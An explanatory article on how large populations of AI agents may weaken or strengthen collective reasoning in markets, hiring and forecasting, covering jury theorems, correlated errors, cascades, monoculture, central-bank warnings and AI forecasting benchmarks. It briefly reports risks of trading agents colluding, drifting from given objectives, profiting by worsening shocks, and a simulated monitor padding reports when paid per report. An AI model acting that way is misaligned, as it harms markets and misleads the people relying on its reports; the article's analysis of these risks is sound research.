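# How large numbers of AI agents affect collective reasoning in markets and institutions

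## What a group's judgment depends on, and where AI agents now take part

Collective reasoning is the process that turns a group's separate information and judgments into a shared price, belief or decision. In a stock market, thousands of buyers and sellers who each know a little about a company arrive at one share price. Jurors vote on a verdict, and scientists test and dispute one another's results, sometimes for decades, until most of a field accepts a finding. Until recently, nearly all the participants were people, or programs that followed rules people had written. AI agents are now joining them. These are AI systems that pursue a task through many steps and act, for example by trading, posting, buying or reviewing, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a language model, a system such as Claude or GPT that is trained on a vast body of text, and a very large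 number of agents can run on the same model.

Some researchers expect large numbers of AI agents to weaken collective reasoning, leading to worse prices, beliefs and decisions. Others expect the agents to improve it, and a third group thinks the rules of the market or institution matter more than the agents do. The dispute draws on a few older results about groups, which mathematicians and economists developed with human voters and traders in mind.

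### Why a group can be wiser than its members

The oldest of these results is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the votes are independent, so knowing that one voter was right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

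The gain is large even when the voters are mediocre. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Of 101 such voters, roughly 61 will vote correctly on an average question, and the count is usually within about five of that. It falls to 50 or below, making the majority wrong, on about one question in fifty. The majority is rarely wrong because different voters make mistakes on different questions.

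If 100 of the 101 voters copy the remaining one, the vote is always unanimous, and it is right 60% of the time.

A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but it does not make their votes independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns. Voters may still have read the same witness report, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same overheated room. Such common causes tend to push their votes the same way. If one voter gets a case wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. AI agents that run on one model share an extreme form of common cause, because the same training shapes every judgment even if they never communicate.

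A small change to the example shows the effect. Suppose voters are still right 60% of the time overall, but the evidence is sound on three questions in four and misleading on the fourth. Each voter is right 70% of the time on the sound questions and 30% of the time on the misleading ones, and the votes are otherwise independent. A majority of 101 voters now gets almost every sound question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so it is right about 75% of the time, and adding more voters won't improve that. This is better than a single voter's 60% but well below the earlier 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that one can defend the claim that larger groups do better, but not the claim that huge groups become infallible.

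### What correlated errors cost

Prices and forecasts work more like averages than like votes, and for averages there is an exact formula for the cost of correlation. Take N judges who each estimate the same quantity. Let each judge's errors average out to zero over many questions, with variance s² (the average squared error). Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance r·s², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging over N judges divides the variance of the private part by N. It does nothing to the shared part, which is the same number in every judgment. The variance of the group's average is therefore

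(1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

With r = 0.5, ten judges reduce the variance from s² to 0.05s² + 0.5s² = 0.55s². A thousand judges reduce it to 0.5005s², so the additional 990 contribute almost nothing. A thousand independent judges would reduce it to 0.001s².

The effective number of independent judges puts this on a more intuitive scale. It is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual, correlated group. The average of n independent judges has variance s²/n. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for n gives

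n = N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

As N grows, n approaches 1/r. For r = 0.5 the ceiling is 2.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Effective number, 10 judges | Effective number, 1,000 judges | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The row for 0.1 is perhaps the surprising one, because a correlation that weak would be easy to overlook in any pair of judges, yet it makes a thousand judges worth about ten independent ones. Decision analysts knew of the problem long before language models existed. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth no more than a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly.

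A group's judgment also depends on how accurate its members are, and the more accurate judges may be less independent of one another. In an invented example, AI judges have s² = 1 and r = 0.5, while human judges are much less accurate individually, with s² = 4, but their errors correlate at only 0.1. The average of a thousand AI judges has a variance of 0.50, which is better than the average of ten people (0.76) but worse than that of a thousand people (0.40). Averaging the two large groups together lowers the variance to 0.23, better than either group alone, provided the people's errors are uncorrelated with the AI judges' errors. That condition would be less likely to hold if the people began asking the same models for advice. The value of r among real language models has to be measured.

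The formula does not account for a bias that all judges share on every question. If every judge always guesses 10% too high, the average is 10% too high however many judges there are.

### Information cascades

When people decide in sequence and can see earlier decisions, the group can go wrong even if everyone is rational and has independent private information. Economists call the result an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each participant rationally copies earlier ones and so adds no new information.

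Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal, perhaps a quick test or a tip from a friend, that is right 70% of the time. Each can see earlier people's choices but not their signals, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

The first person follows her signal, so everyone after her can tell what it was. The second person also follows his own signal, even if it disagrees with her choice, because the evidence is then one against one and he trusts his own. His choice therefore reveals his signal too. If the first two people agree, the third copies them whatever her own signal is, because it would be outnumbered if it disagreed. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth person is in the same situation and copies too, as does everyone later in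 the line. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel and the third person decides as if she were first.

For each such pair, both signals are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases the process restarts. The eventual cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. By the time ten people have chosen, a cascade has started in nearly 99% of cases, and adding more people after that does not change the outcome. A majority vote of five people, each using only their own signal, would be about as accurate as the whole line. With 101 voters, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

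People behave this way in the laboratory. In an experiment from the 1990s, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had participants privately draw a ball from one of two urns and then announce in turn which urn they thought it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 runs. A cascade is one form of herding, the broader term for following others instead of one's own information. Herding also includes going along with the majority to protect one's reputation.

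Cascades are easy to break because a long run of identical choices may be based on only two people's private information. One published test result can reverse the run. Institutions have also found ways to prevent cascades. In many military courts, for example, the lowest-ranking officer votes first so that junior officers cannot simply follow their seniors. An AI agent that reads other agents' posts or trades before making its own may follow them even when its own information points the other way.

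### How prices carry information

Market participants also watch one another, but through prices, which have a good record of combining scattered facts. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in fragments, held by people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let those people act on one another's knowledge without exchanging it. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know which happened.

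*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes how a prediction market combines what its traders know, a process economists call information aggregation. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not, so they can read the price as a probability. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells, and one who thinks it is too low buys. The others see the price move, try to infer what the person behind the order knew, revise their own estimates and trade. Ideally, this continues until the price reflects everything the traders know.

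A moving price also gives some protection against cascades. As buyers follow one another, the price rises, and a trader with private reasons to think the asset overpriced has more to gain by selling. The product example lacks this protection because the hundredth adopter pays the same price as the first.

The ideal case requires traders to reason about what others know and what they believe about one another, which human traders only partly manage. Galanis cites an analysis by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. This shortfall also affects managers, lenders and regulators, who use prices to guide their own decisions.

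Hayek's account leaves open who finds the facts. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that a perfectly informative price would remove any reason to look for them. Research into a company costs money. If the share price already revealed everything the researchers had found, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price, and nobody would pay for research. That situation can't last, but neither can one in which nobody does any research, because the price then contains no information and the first trader to pay for some can make a large profit.

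Grossman and Stiglitz resolved the paradox by assuming that some trading has nothing to do with value, as when an investor sells shares to pay for a house. This noise prevents uninformed traders from working out exactly what informed traders know by looking at the price. As more traders pay for research, the price reflects more of what they learn, and the advantage of being informed shrinks until it just covers the cost of the research. The market settles at that point, with prices that are only partly informative.

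New technology can shift that balance in either direction. If it lowers the cost of research, more traders will do it. But if it also makes it easier to infer what researchers know from their trades, they earn less and so do less research. Galanis cites 2018 work by Weller showing that conventional algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering, so prices reflect less about the underlying businesses. Language-model agents could plausibly have both effects at once, since they can read company filings and watch order flow at low cost.

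### Where AI agents act in late 2026

Automated trading is decades old. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) use autonomy to distinguish AI agents from conventional trading algorithms. A user may give an agent a broad goal, but the agent must make most of the decisions itself. Conventional algorithms follow strategies their firms programmed, so on this view any pattern they produce together results from human design choices. When a language model chooses the strategy, the firm or customer using it may not know in advance what the model will do.

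The best-documented deployment is at Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors. It opened its accounts to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). The customer puts money in a separate account and connects an agent, which can then place orders without the customer's input on each. The service began as a trial limited to shares. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) quoted a company executive as saying that some people were setting up hypotheses and others were rebalancing their portfolios. The customer bears the risk, and Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

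By 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened these accounts and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Few of these uses can have been trades, since looking up a price also counts as a use. On an earnings call in late October, the company said agentic accounts held over $250 million, according to a transcript published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was roughly 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers held on the platform. The chief executive, Vlad Tenev, added that adoption was accelerating.

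Robinhood's second, newer product is an agent built into its app for customers with no technical knowledge. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported the launch on the day that Robinhood itself described the agents as "coming soon". They were live by the October call, though Tenev described the in-app features as still at an early stage. A setting that requires the customer to approve each trade is on by default. With it on, the system is not an AI agent in the strict sense, although the idea for the trade still comes from the model. As of September, Robinhood had announced but not released Loops, a feature that would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

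The in-app agents also show that many accounts can come to depend on a few models. 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026) lists three models that customers can choose from: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Suppose that customers split evenly among the three, that the errors of agents on the same model correlate at 0.5, and that agents on different models err independently, which probably overstates their independence. The effective number of independent judges could then never exceed six, however many of Robinhood's nearly 30 million customers signed up. Differences in customers' instructions and data might lower the correlation among agents on the same model, and customers who connect their own agents can use other models.

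Professional traders were more cautious as of the summer. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech on 30 June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

In shopping and payments, Breeden said, consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, with a person making the purchase, while technology firms, payment systems and merchants worked on automating that last step. Some agents can already complete purchases. Robinhood's May launch included a virtual credit card that a customer's agent can use to buy things up to a set limit, and the customer decides whether to approve each purchase. Kirui (2026) noted in *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* that Mastercard and the bank Santander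 had by then tested a payment that an AI agent executed from start to finish.

Comparable counts are hard to find for online platforms and scientific research. Agents interact openly with one another on some platforms, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that open-ended communities of agents are emerging. But they also argue that nobody has yet built an AI agent society in the full sense, with a large population of autonomous agents that pursue their own or their users' objectives under shared rules and influence one another over time. Commercial chatbots are numerous enough, but Lee and colleagues observe that they form no lasting relationships with one another. Most experiments let agents interact but include too few of them, or give them a common goal. The jury theorem and the variance formula still apply, because neither requires the agents to be in contact.

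## The view that many AI agents weaken collective reasoning

People who expect AI agents to damage collective reasoning start from the fact that agents can make the same mistakes even if they never interact. Their argument has four steps. First, many decision-makers come to rely on the same few models. Second, the agents running on those models react to events together. Third, people stop doing some of the work that used to bring in new information. Fourth, whoever steers the models, or runs enough accounts, gains influence over a great many judgments at once. It is possible to accept some steps and reject others because they have different origins. Computer scientists worked out the first, while concern about the second comes mostly from central banks.

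### Monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, researchers call it monoculture. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region planted with one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions in normal times, even though it is more accurate than the people it replaces. This is worse than the trade-off the farming comparison suggests, in which decisions improve in normal times but there is a risk of disaster in unusual ones.

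In their model, firms rank the same job applicants and take turns hiring in a random order. Each firm hires the highest person on its ranking who is still available. A firm can rank applicants with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of other firms' mistakes, or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to every buyer.

In an invented example with the same rules, two firms each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary, so all that matters is whether either firm hires the outstanding one. A firm's own evaluator ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking her first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%.

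If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that hires first misses the best applicant 30% of the time. The second firm then chooses from its own list, without the ordinary applicant already hired, and misses her 22.5% of the time. Both firms therefore miss her in about 7% of cases (0.30 × 0.225). If both firms use the same algorithm, the second firm just hires the next name on the same list, so she goes unhired whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which is 10% of the time.

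Neither firm can escape this by acting alone. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 47% | 43% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 53% | 45% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy it, and each ends up with 45% when it could have had 47%. Their best available arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm, which finds her 95.5% of the time. Two equally accurate algorithms with independent errors would find her 97% of the time, so the damage comes from both firms using the same algorithm rather than from automation itself.

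Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version for two firms. For any level of accuracy among human evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose, even though together they would hire better people if neither used it. The proof requires two conditions. First, a less accurate rival must leave better applicants for the other firm. Second, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on the same list. A firm therefore does better with a new ranking than by taking the second name on the old one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver sensibly takes it.

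In the invented case, the trap exists only while the algorithm ranks the best applicant first between about 76% and 86% of the time (with its remaining rankings split evenly between second and third place). Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluator, and above it, the shared algorithm beats two independent people. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated for typical cases are also small. The loss is about 4% in an example with three candidates, and in one with three firms, the average per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They did construct extreme cases in which the shared algorithm leads firms to hire people who cost more than they produce. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, sharing a ranking can be better than using an equally accurate independent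 one.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the welfare lost in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture in such a market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The worst-case loss in other models of monoculture is still unknown.

A pessimist can accept all this and still answer that a small loss is easy to overlook. Kleinberg and Raghavan themselves note that without a sudden failure to draw attention, the harm can continue at a low level for a long time. It also falls heavily on particular people, since an applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates gets the same low rating everywhere. The same could happen to a new company looking for investors, or to a sound but unusual scientific paper if every journal's reviewing agent ran on the same model.

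### Simultaneous reaction

In the hiring example, the firms lose a second opinion. In financial markets, agents that think alike may also trade at the same moment, and the volume of buying or selling then becomes the problem.

Suppose 1,000 agents manage equal sums, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a certain type of news as a reason to sell. If their errors are independent, about 50 of them sell each time such news arrives, and hardly ever more than 75. If they all misread the same items, all 1,000 sell 5% of the time and none sell otherwise. Average sales are the same in both cases. But if other traders can absorb 100 sales without prices falling, only the shared errors cause a fall. A supervisor who tested the agents one at a time would find the same 5% error rate in both cases.

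Breeden raised roughly this concern in her June 2026 speech. She said that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. In her view, the question is now also whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do, in addition to whether each firm uses its models well. She conceded that trading firms were still cautious.

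Jonathan Hall, a former investment banker, has been giving similar warnings for longer. He sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. His *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) discussed what he called deep trading agents, AI strategies that run with some independence from human traders, who only partly understand them. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* quoted him as saying that these agents might increase efficiency in good times and yet lead to an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market". *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024) reported his further warning that, even if the agents don't behave alike, a network might learn to profit by making a shock worse. For example, a trader that has already sold gains if others panic.

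In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, but that herding was a potential one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches* feed). Jakubowski (2026) reported the next day, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, that Hall had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the readiness of other traders to buy when someone needs to sell.

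The committee as a whole followed two weeks later with the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee reasoned that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended. Moving one's savings after bad news about a bank is reasonable, but a bank that could repay nervous customers over a week might be unable to repay them all within an hour. The Bank's AI Consortium, a group of outside experts, had discussed a related problem in February. Its *Artificial Intelligence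 Consortium minutes* (Bank of England, 2026) say that agents may act too fast for the usual human checks, including kill switches.

The committee concedes that firms still make only limited use of agents in the functions the financial system depends on. Business Quarter also gives figures from an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator:

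| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These are shares of firms, not of trades or money, so they can't show how much of a market would move if the agents moved together. A few large firms in the last row could affect the market more than hundreds of small ones in the first. The Bank's warnings all concern what could happen as firms give agents more authority, and none describes a crash that AI agents have already caused.

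### Displaced research and lost signals

A population of agents could also weaken collective reasoning by discouraging people from doing research. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that research is profitable only while prices don't already reflect what it would find, and agents that read every company filing within seconds leave less to find. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, cite a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4 could predict share returns from news about individual companies, but less well as the use of language models spread. Chen and colleagues infer that processing some kinds of information may become less valuable, which would change the incentive to gather it.

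The finding may also be harmless. If agents quickly build public news into the price, the price becomes more accurate and people who read the news later have nothing left to predict from it. Chen and colleagues note an old argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that trading early on facts due for release anyway earns a private profit but does society little good. The pessimistic conclusion therefore also requires that the people who lose income from reading public news are the same people who would have found facts nobody else had. For example, an analyst might both read filings and call suppliers. If reading filings no longer makes money, her employer may not keep her on just to call suppliers. It is equally conceivable that she would keep her job and spend all her time calling them.

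The other half of this step concerns signals that people trusted because they took effort, such as a carefully tailored job application. Suppose half the applicants for a job suit it well. Writing a tailored letter takes them an hour, because they know the work, and 60% of them do it. Poorly suited applicants would need an afternoon, and only 20% do it. An employer who receives a tailored letter can then be 75% confident that its writer suits the job. If a language model writes such letters in seconds and 95% of both groups send one, the employer's confidence falls to 50%, the same as it would be without a letter, even though every letter may be better written than before.

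Galdin and Silbert (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues cite, found that generative AI had already made written applications a less useful signal in an online labour market. Grant proposals, letters to officials and detailed product reviews may have the same problem, since their readers also treat effort as a sign of ability or sincerity.

Whether a group loses information as a result depends partly on what it can use instead. An employer can set a supervised test, though that costs more than reading a letter. The loss also depends on what people pay for. Chen and colleagues simulated prediction markets in which a monitor supplied evidence about how contracts should pay out. When the sponsor paid for each report, the monitor filled the record with repeats, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation.

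### Influence at scale

The last step is about people who intend harm, or who at least want to push a group's judgment in their own direction, whereas the earlier steps can happen without anyone intending harm. The main source is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 contributors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. The report sorts the dangers into three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents that ought to compete collude. It then lists seven factors that make such failures more likely.

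Several entries in their list are relevant to collective reasoning. The network effects include correlated failures among similar agents, and the security risks include attacks by swarms of agents and "social engineering at scale", the mass manipulation of people. The ethical concerns include destabilising what people know and believe. Much of this is possible because a developer can train a model once and then run millions of copies. A change to the model by the developer, a government or an intruder therefore affects every judgment made with it.

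Someone without access to a model can run many accounts instead. In the Condorcet example, the majority of 101 voters was right about 98% of the time. If one person adds 20 fake accounts that always vote for the wrong answer, that falls to about 51%. The fake accounts cast only about one vote in six, but they make the group less reliable than a single honest voter, who is right 60% of the time. Running 20 convincing identities used to take a lot of work, and AI agents make it easier.

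Markets are less exposed to fake accounts, because opening 20 accounts with no money in them does not move a price. But someone can still manipulate a market by steering a model that thousands of investors use to invest their own savings. Changing one model has little effect on a jury or a panel of reviewers if few of its members consult that model.

Hammond and colleagues argue that developers test AI systems one at a time and so miss dangers that arise only when the systems interact. They also argue that giving every agent good intentions towards its own user would not be enough, because users' interests conflict. Their report catalogues risks and, as they acknowledge, almost entirely leaves out the possible benefits of many agents, such as help with cooperation. It supports the claim that these harms can occur but does not estimate whether they outweigh the benefits.

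### What the argument needs

Each step rests on a factual premise that evidence could overturn.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Agents make largely the same errors, even with different instructions and data | Low correlations between the errors of agents in real use |
| Shared models are not accurate enough to make up for the lost independence | Groups that rely on one model reaching better joint decisions than groups of independent people |
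| Agents act on the same triggers at the same time, and hold more than other traders can absorb | Agents that split between buying and selling on the same news, or a share of trading that stays small |
| People do less original research, and nothing replaces the signals that cheap text has spoiled | Steady spending on research, prices that reflect more private information, or new signals that agents can't cheaply imitate |
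| Institutions cannot tell one operator with many accounts from many people, or notice when someone has steered a model | Identity checks that hold up, or attempts at steering that leave final decisions unchanged |

The premises are mostly independent, so refuting one does not refute the others. For example, online reviews could become useless while share prices became more accurate. The general conclusion that agents weaken collective reasoning is harder to establish than any single premise, because it requires showing that the harms outweigh the benefits. Agents might share errors, react together and displace some human researchers, yet prices could still become more accurate if each agent was sufficiently better informed than the person it replaced.

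## The view that many AI agents strengthen collective reasoning

People who expect AI agents to improve collective reasoning usually start from the fact that human groups fail to gather or use much of the information available to them. A homeowner accepts the second quote she gets because getting a third would take another evening. An investor with good reasons to keep a share sells it because everyone else is selling. For most questions about the future, nobody makes a careful forecast. Agents might do better because they are cheap to run and don't get tired or frightened.

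### Cheaper search, negotiation and checking

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate work so well. He answered that using a market is costly, because someone has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than telling an employee what to do, the work moves inside a firm. These expenses, which economists call transaction costs, also prevent many trades.

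Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do these tasks at very low cost. Some of the gain would come from agents replacing a paid broker or the user's own effort. More may come from things people would otherwise never attempt because asking, comparing and following up would take too much money or effort.

Suppose a homeowner needs a new roof, and local builders' prices are spread evenly between $8,000 and $12,000. If each quote takes $100 worth of her time, she should ask for five, and the cheapest will average about $8,670. If an agent can get each quote for $1, it should ask for 62, and the cheapest will average about $8,060. Builders who charge $11,000 for ordinary work then lose customers they used to keep, and the remaining prices reflect the cost of building a roof more closely.

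Companies also use people's purchases to infer what they want, but purchases are misleading when people choose badly. Many customers pick a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and firms profit from the mistake. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to choose better, which would reduce that profit and help producers judge demand more accurately.

Agents could also make it practical to use methods that require a lot of information from people. In the deferred acceptance procedure, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each job applicant applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to what they got, and applicants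 gain nothing by misstating their preferences. But everyone has to rank their options, and few people will rank thousands of jobs. An agent could draft the ranking from a user's description in ordinary language. It could also ask questions the user is reluctant to ask in person, such as how much maternity leave an employer offers.

Shahidi and colleagues expect new frictions too. If every household's agent asks for 62 quotes, builders receive about twelve times as many requests for the same number of roofs. Employers already have this problem with job applications. Sellers may respond to easier comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not. Fake identities also become harder to detect. A shopping platform that supplies the agent may steer customers towards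 the products it profits from most. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

The benefit also depends on how agents misunderstand their users. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If agents systematically favour certain marketplaces, prices may no longer reflect this. The paper also describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of partners but represent their users slightly inaccurately. In that model, when enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the stand-ins.

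### Steadier participants

An agent doesn't tire of reading contracts and loses little by waiting, so it can keep many negotiations open for months. Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist advertising that contains no information and websites that nudge people towards choices that profit the site's owner. They add that companies have already begun writing content to influence language models, so agents may have weaknesses of their own.

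Steadiness might also reduce herding, though the benefit depends on the setting. In the earlier example of people deciding in turn whether to adopt a product, someone who copies an established cascade is right about 84% of the time, while someone who uses only their own signal is right 70% of the time. An agent that ignored the crowd would give new information to everyone who decided later, but it would be right less often for its own user, who would presumably prefer an agent that copied.

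In a market this conflict mostly disappears, because the price moves as agents trade, which discourages copying. An agent that relies on its own information can help its user and make the price more accurate. In a Federal Reserve experiment, language models relied more on their own information than people had. But even an agent that feels no fear will sell into a falling market if its user has told it to sell whenever the account drops by 10%.

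Even simple programs can help a group coordinate. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite an experiment in which a small share of randomly behaving bots significantly improved coordination among people on a network. Random moves can free a group that has settled on a poor arrangement. Han and colleagues caution that models of groups of people and bots typically treat the bots as independent, whereas one company may own many of them.

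### Questions that nobody had time for

Chen and colleagues note that prediction markets attract little trading except on prominent questions, because people put money on the questions they are paying attention to. AI agents could change this even if they were no more accurate than good human forecasters.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and hiring a team of them can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Alexander asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of common colds was to halve by 2040. The system used several subagents, gathered 212 sources and answered 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

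At that price, a charity or a curious reader can commission a forecast that only a large institution would have paid for before. Alexander also expects prediction markets where hundreds of agents bet on each question and anyone can add a new one. The same reasoning applies to checking a scientific paper that no referee has time to go through line by line, or a councillor's claim about a local budget. The evidence is better for forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened.

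### How AI forecasters compare with people

Language models had caught up with ordinary crowds at forecasting by 2024, when Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the median public forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year on ForecastBench, the institute's continuously updated test.

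Bots are now compared with experts. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and a much larger field of bots answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus selects the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer, then combines each team's forecasts. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The latest figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

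| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots and the professionals now score too closely to tell which is better, but this doesn't show that they are equal. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the plausible range for the bots' score was −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

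In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences between the questions they answered and those the AI systems answered. Good Judgment, a forecasting company whose business depends on superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the systems were compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts rather than with people forecasting now. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

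People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

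These results cover ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. Voters and ministers often need answers to these questions most. AI is also weak at forecasting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of open mathematical questions) that year, but it has since solved one.

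A forecast can also be accurate without adding anything to what a group knows. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current market price, so an entrant can do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site had done worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the lucky results expected from so many attempts, Dominus found that none had reliably beaten the price, and neither had the superforecasters.

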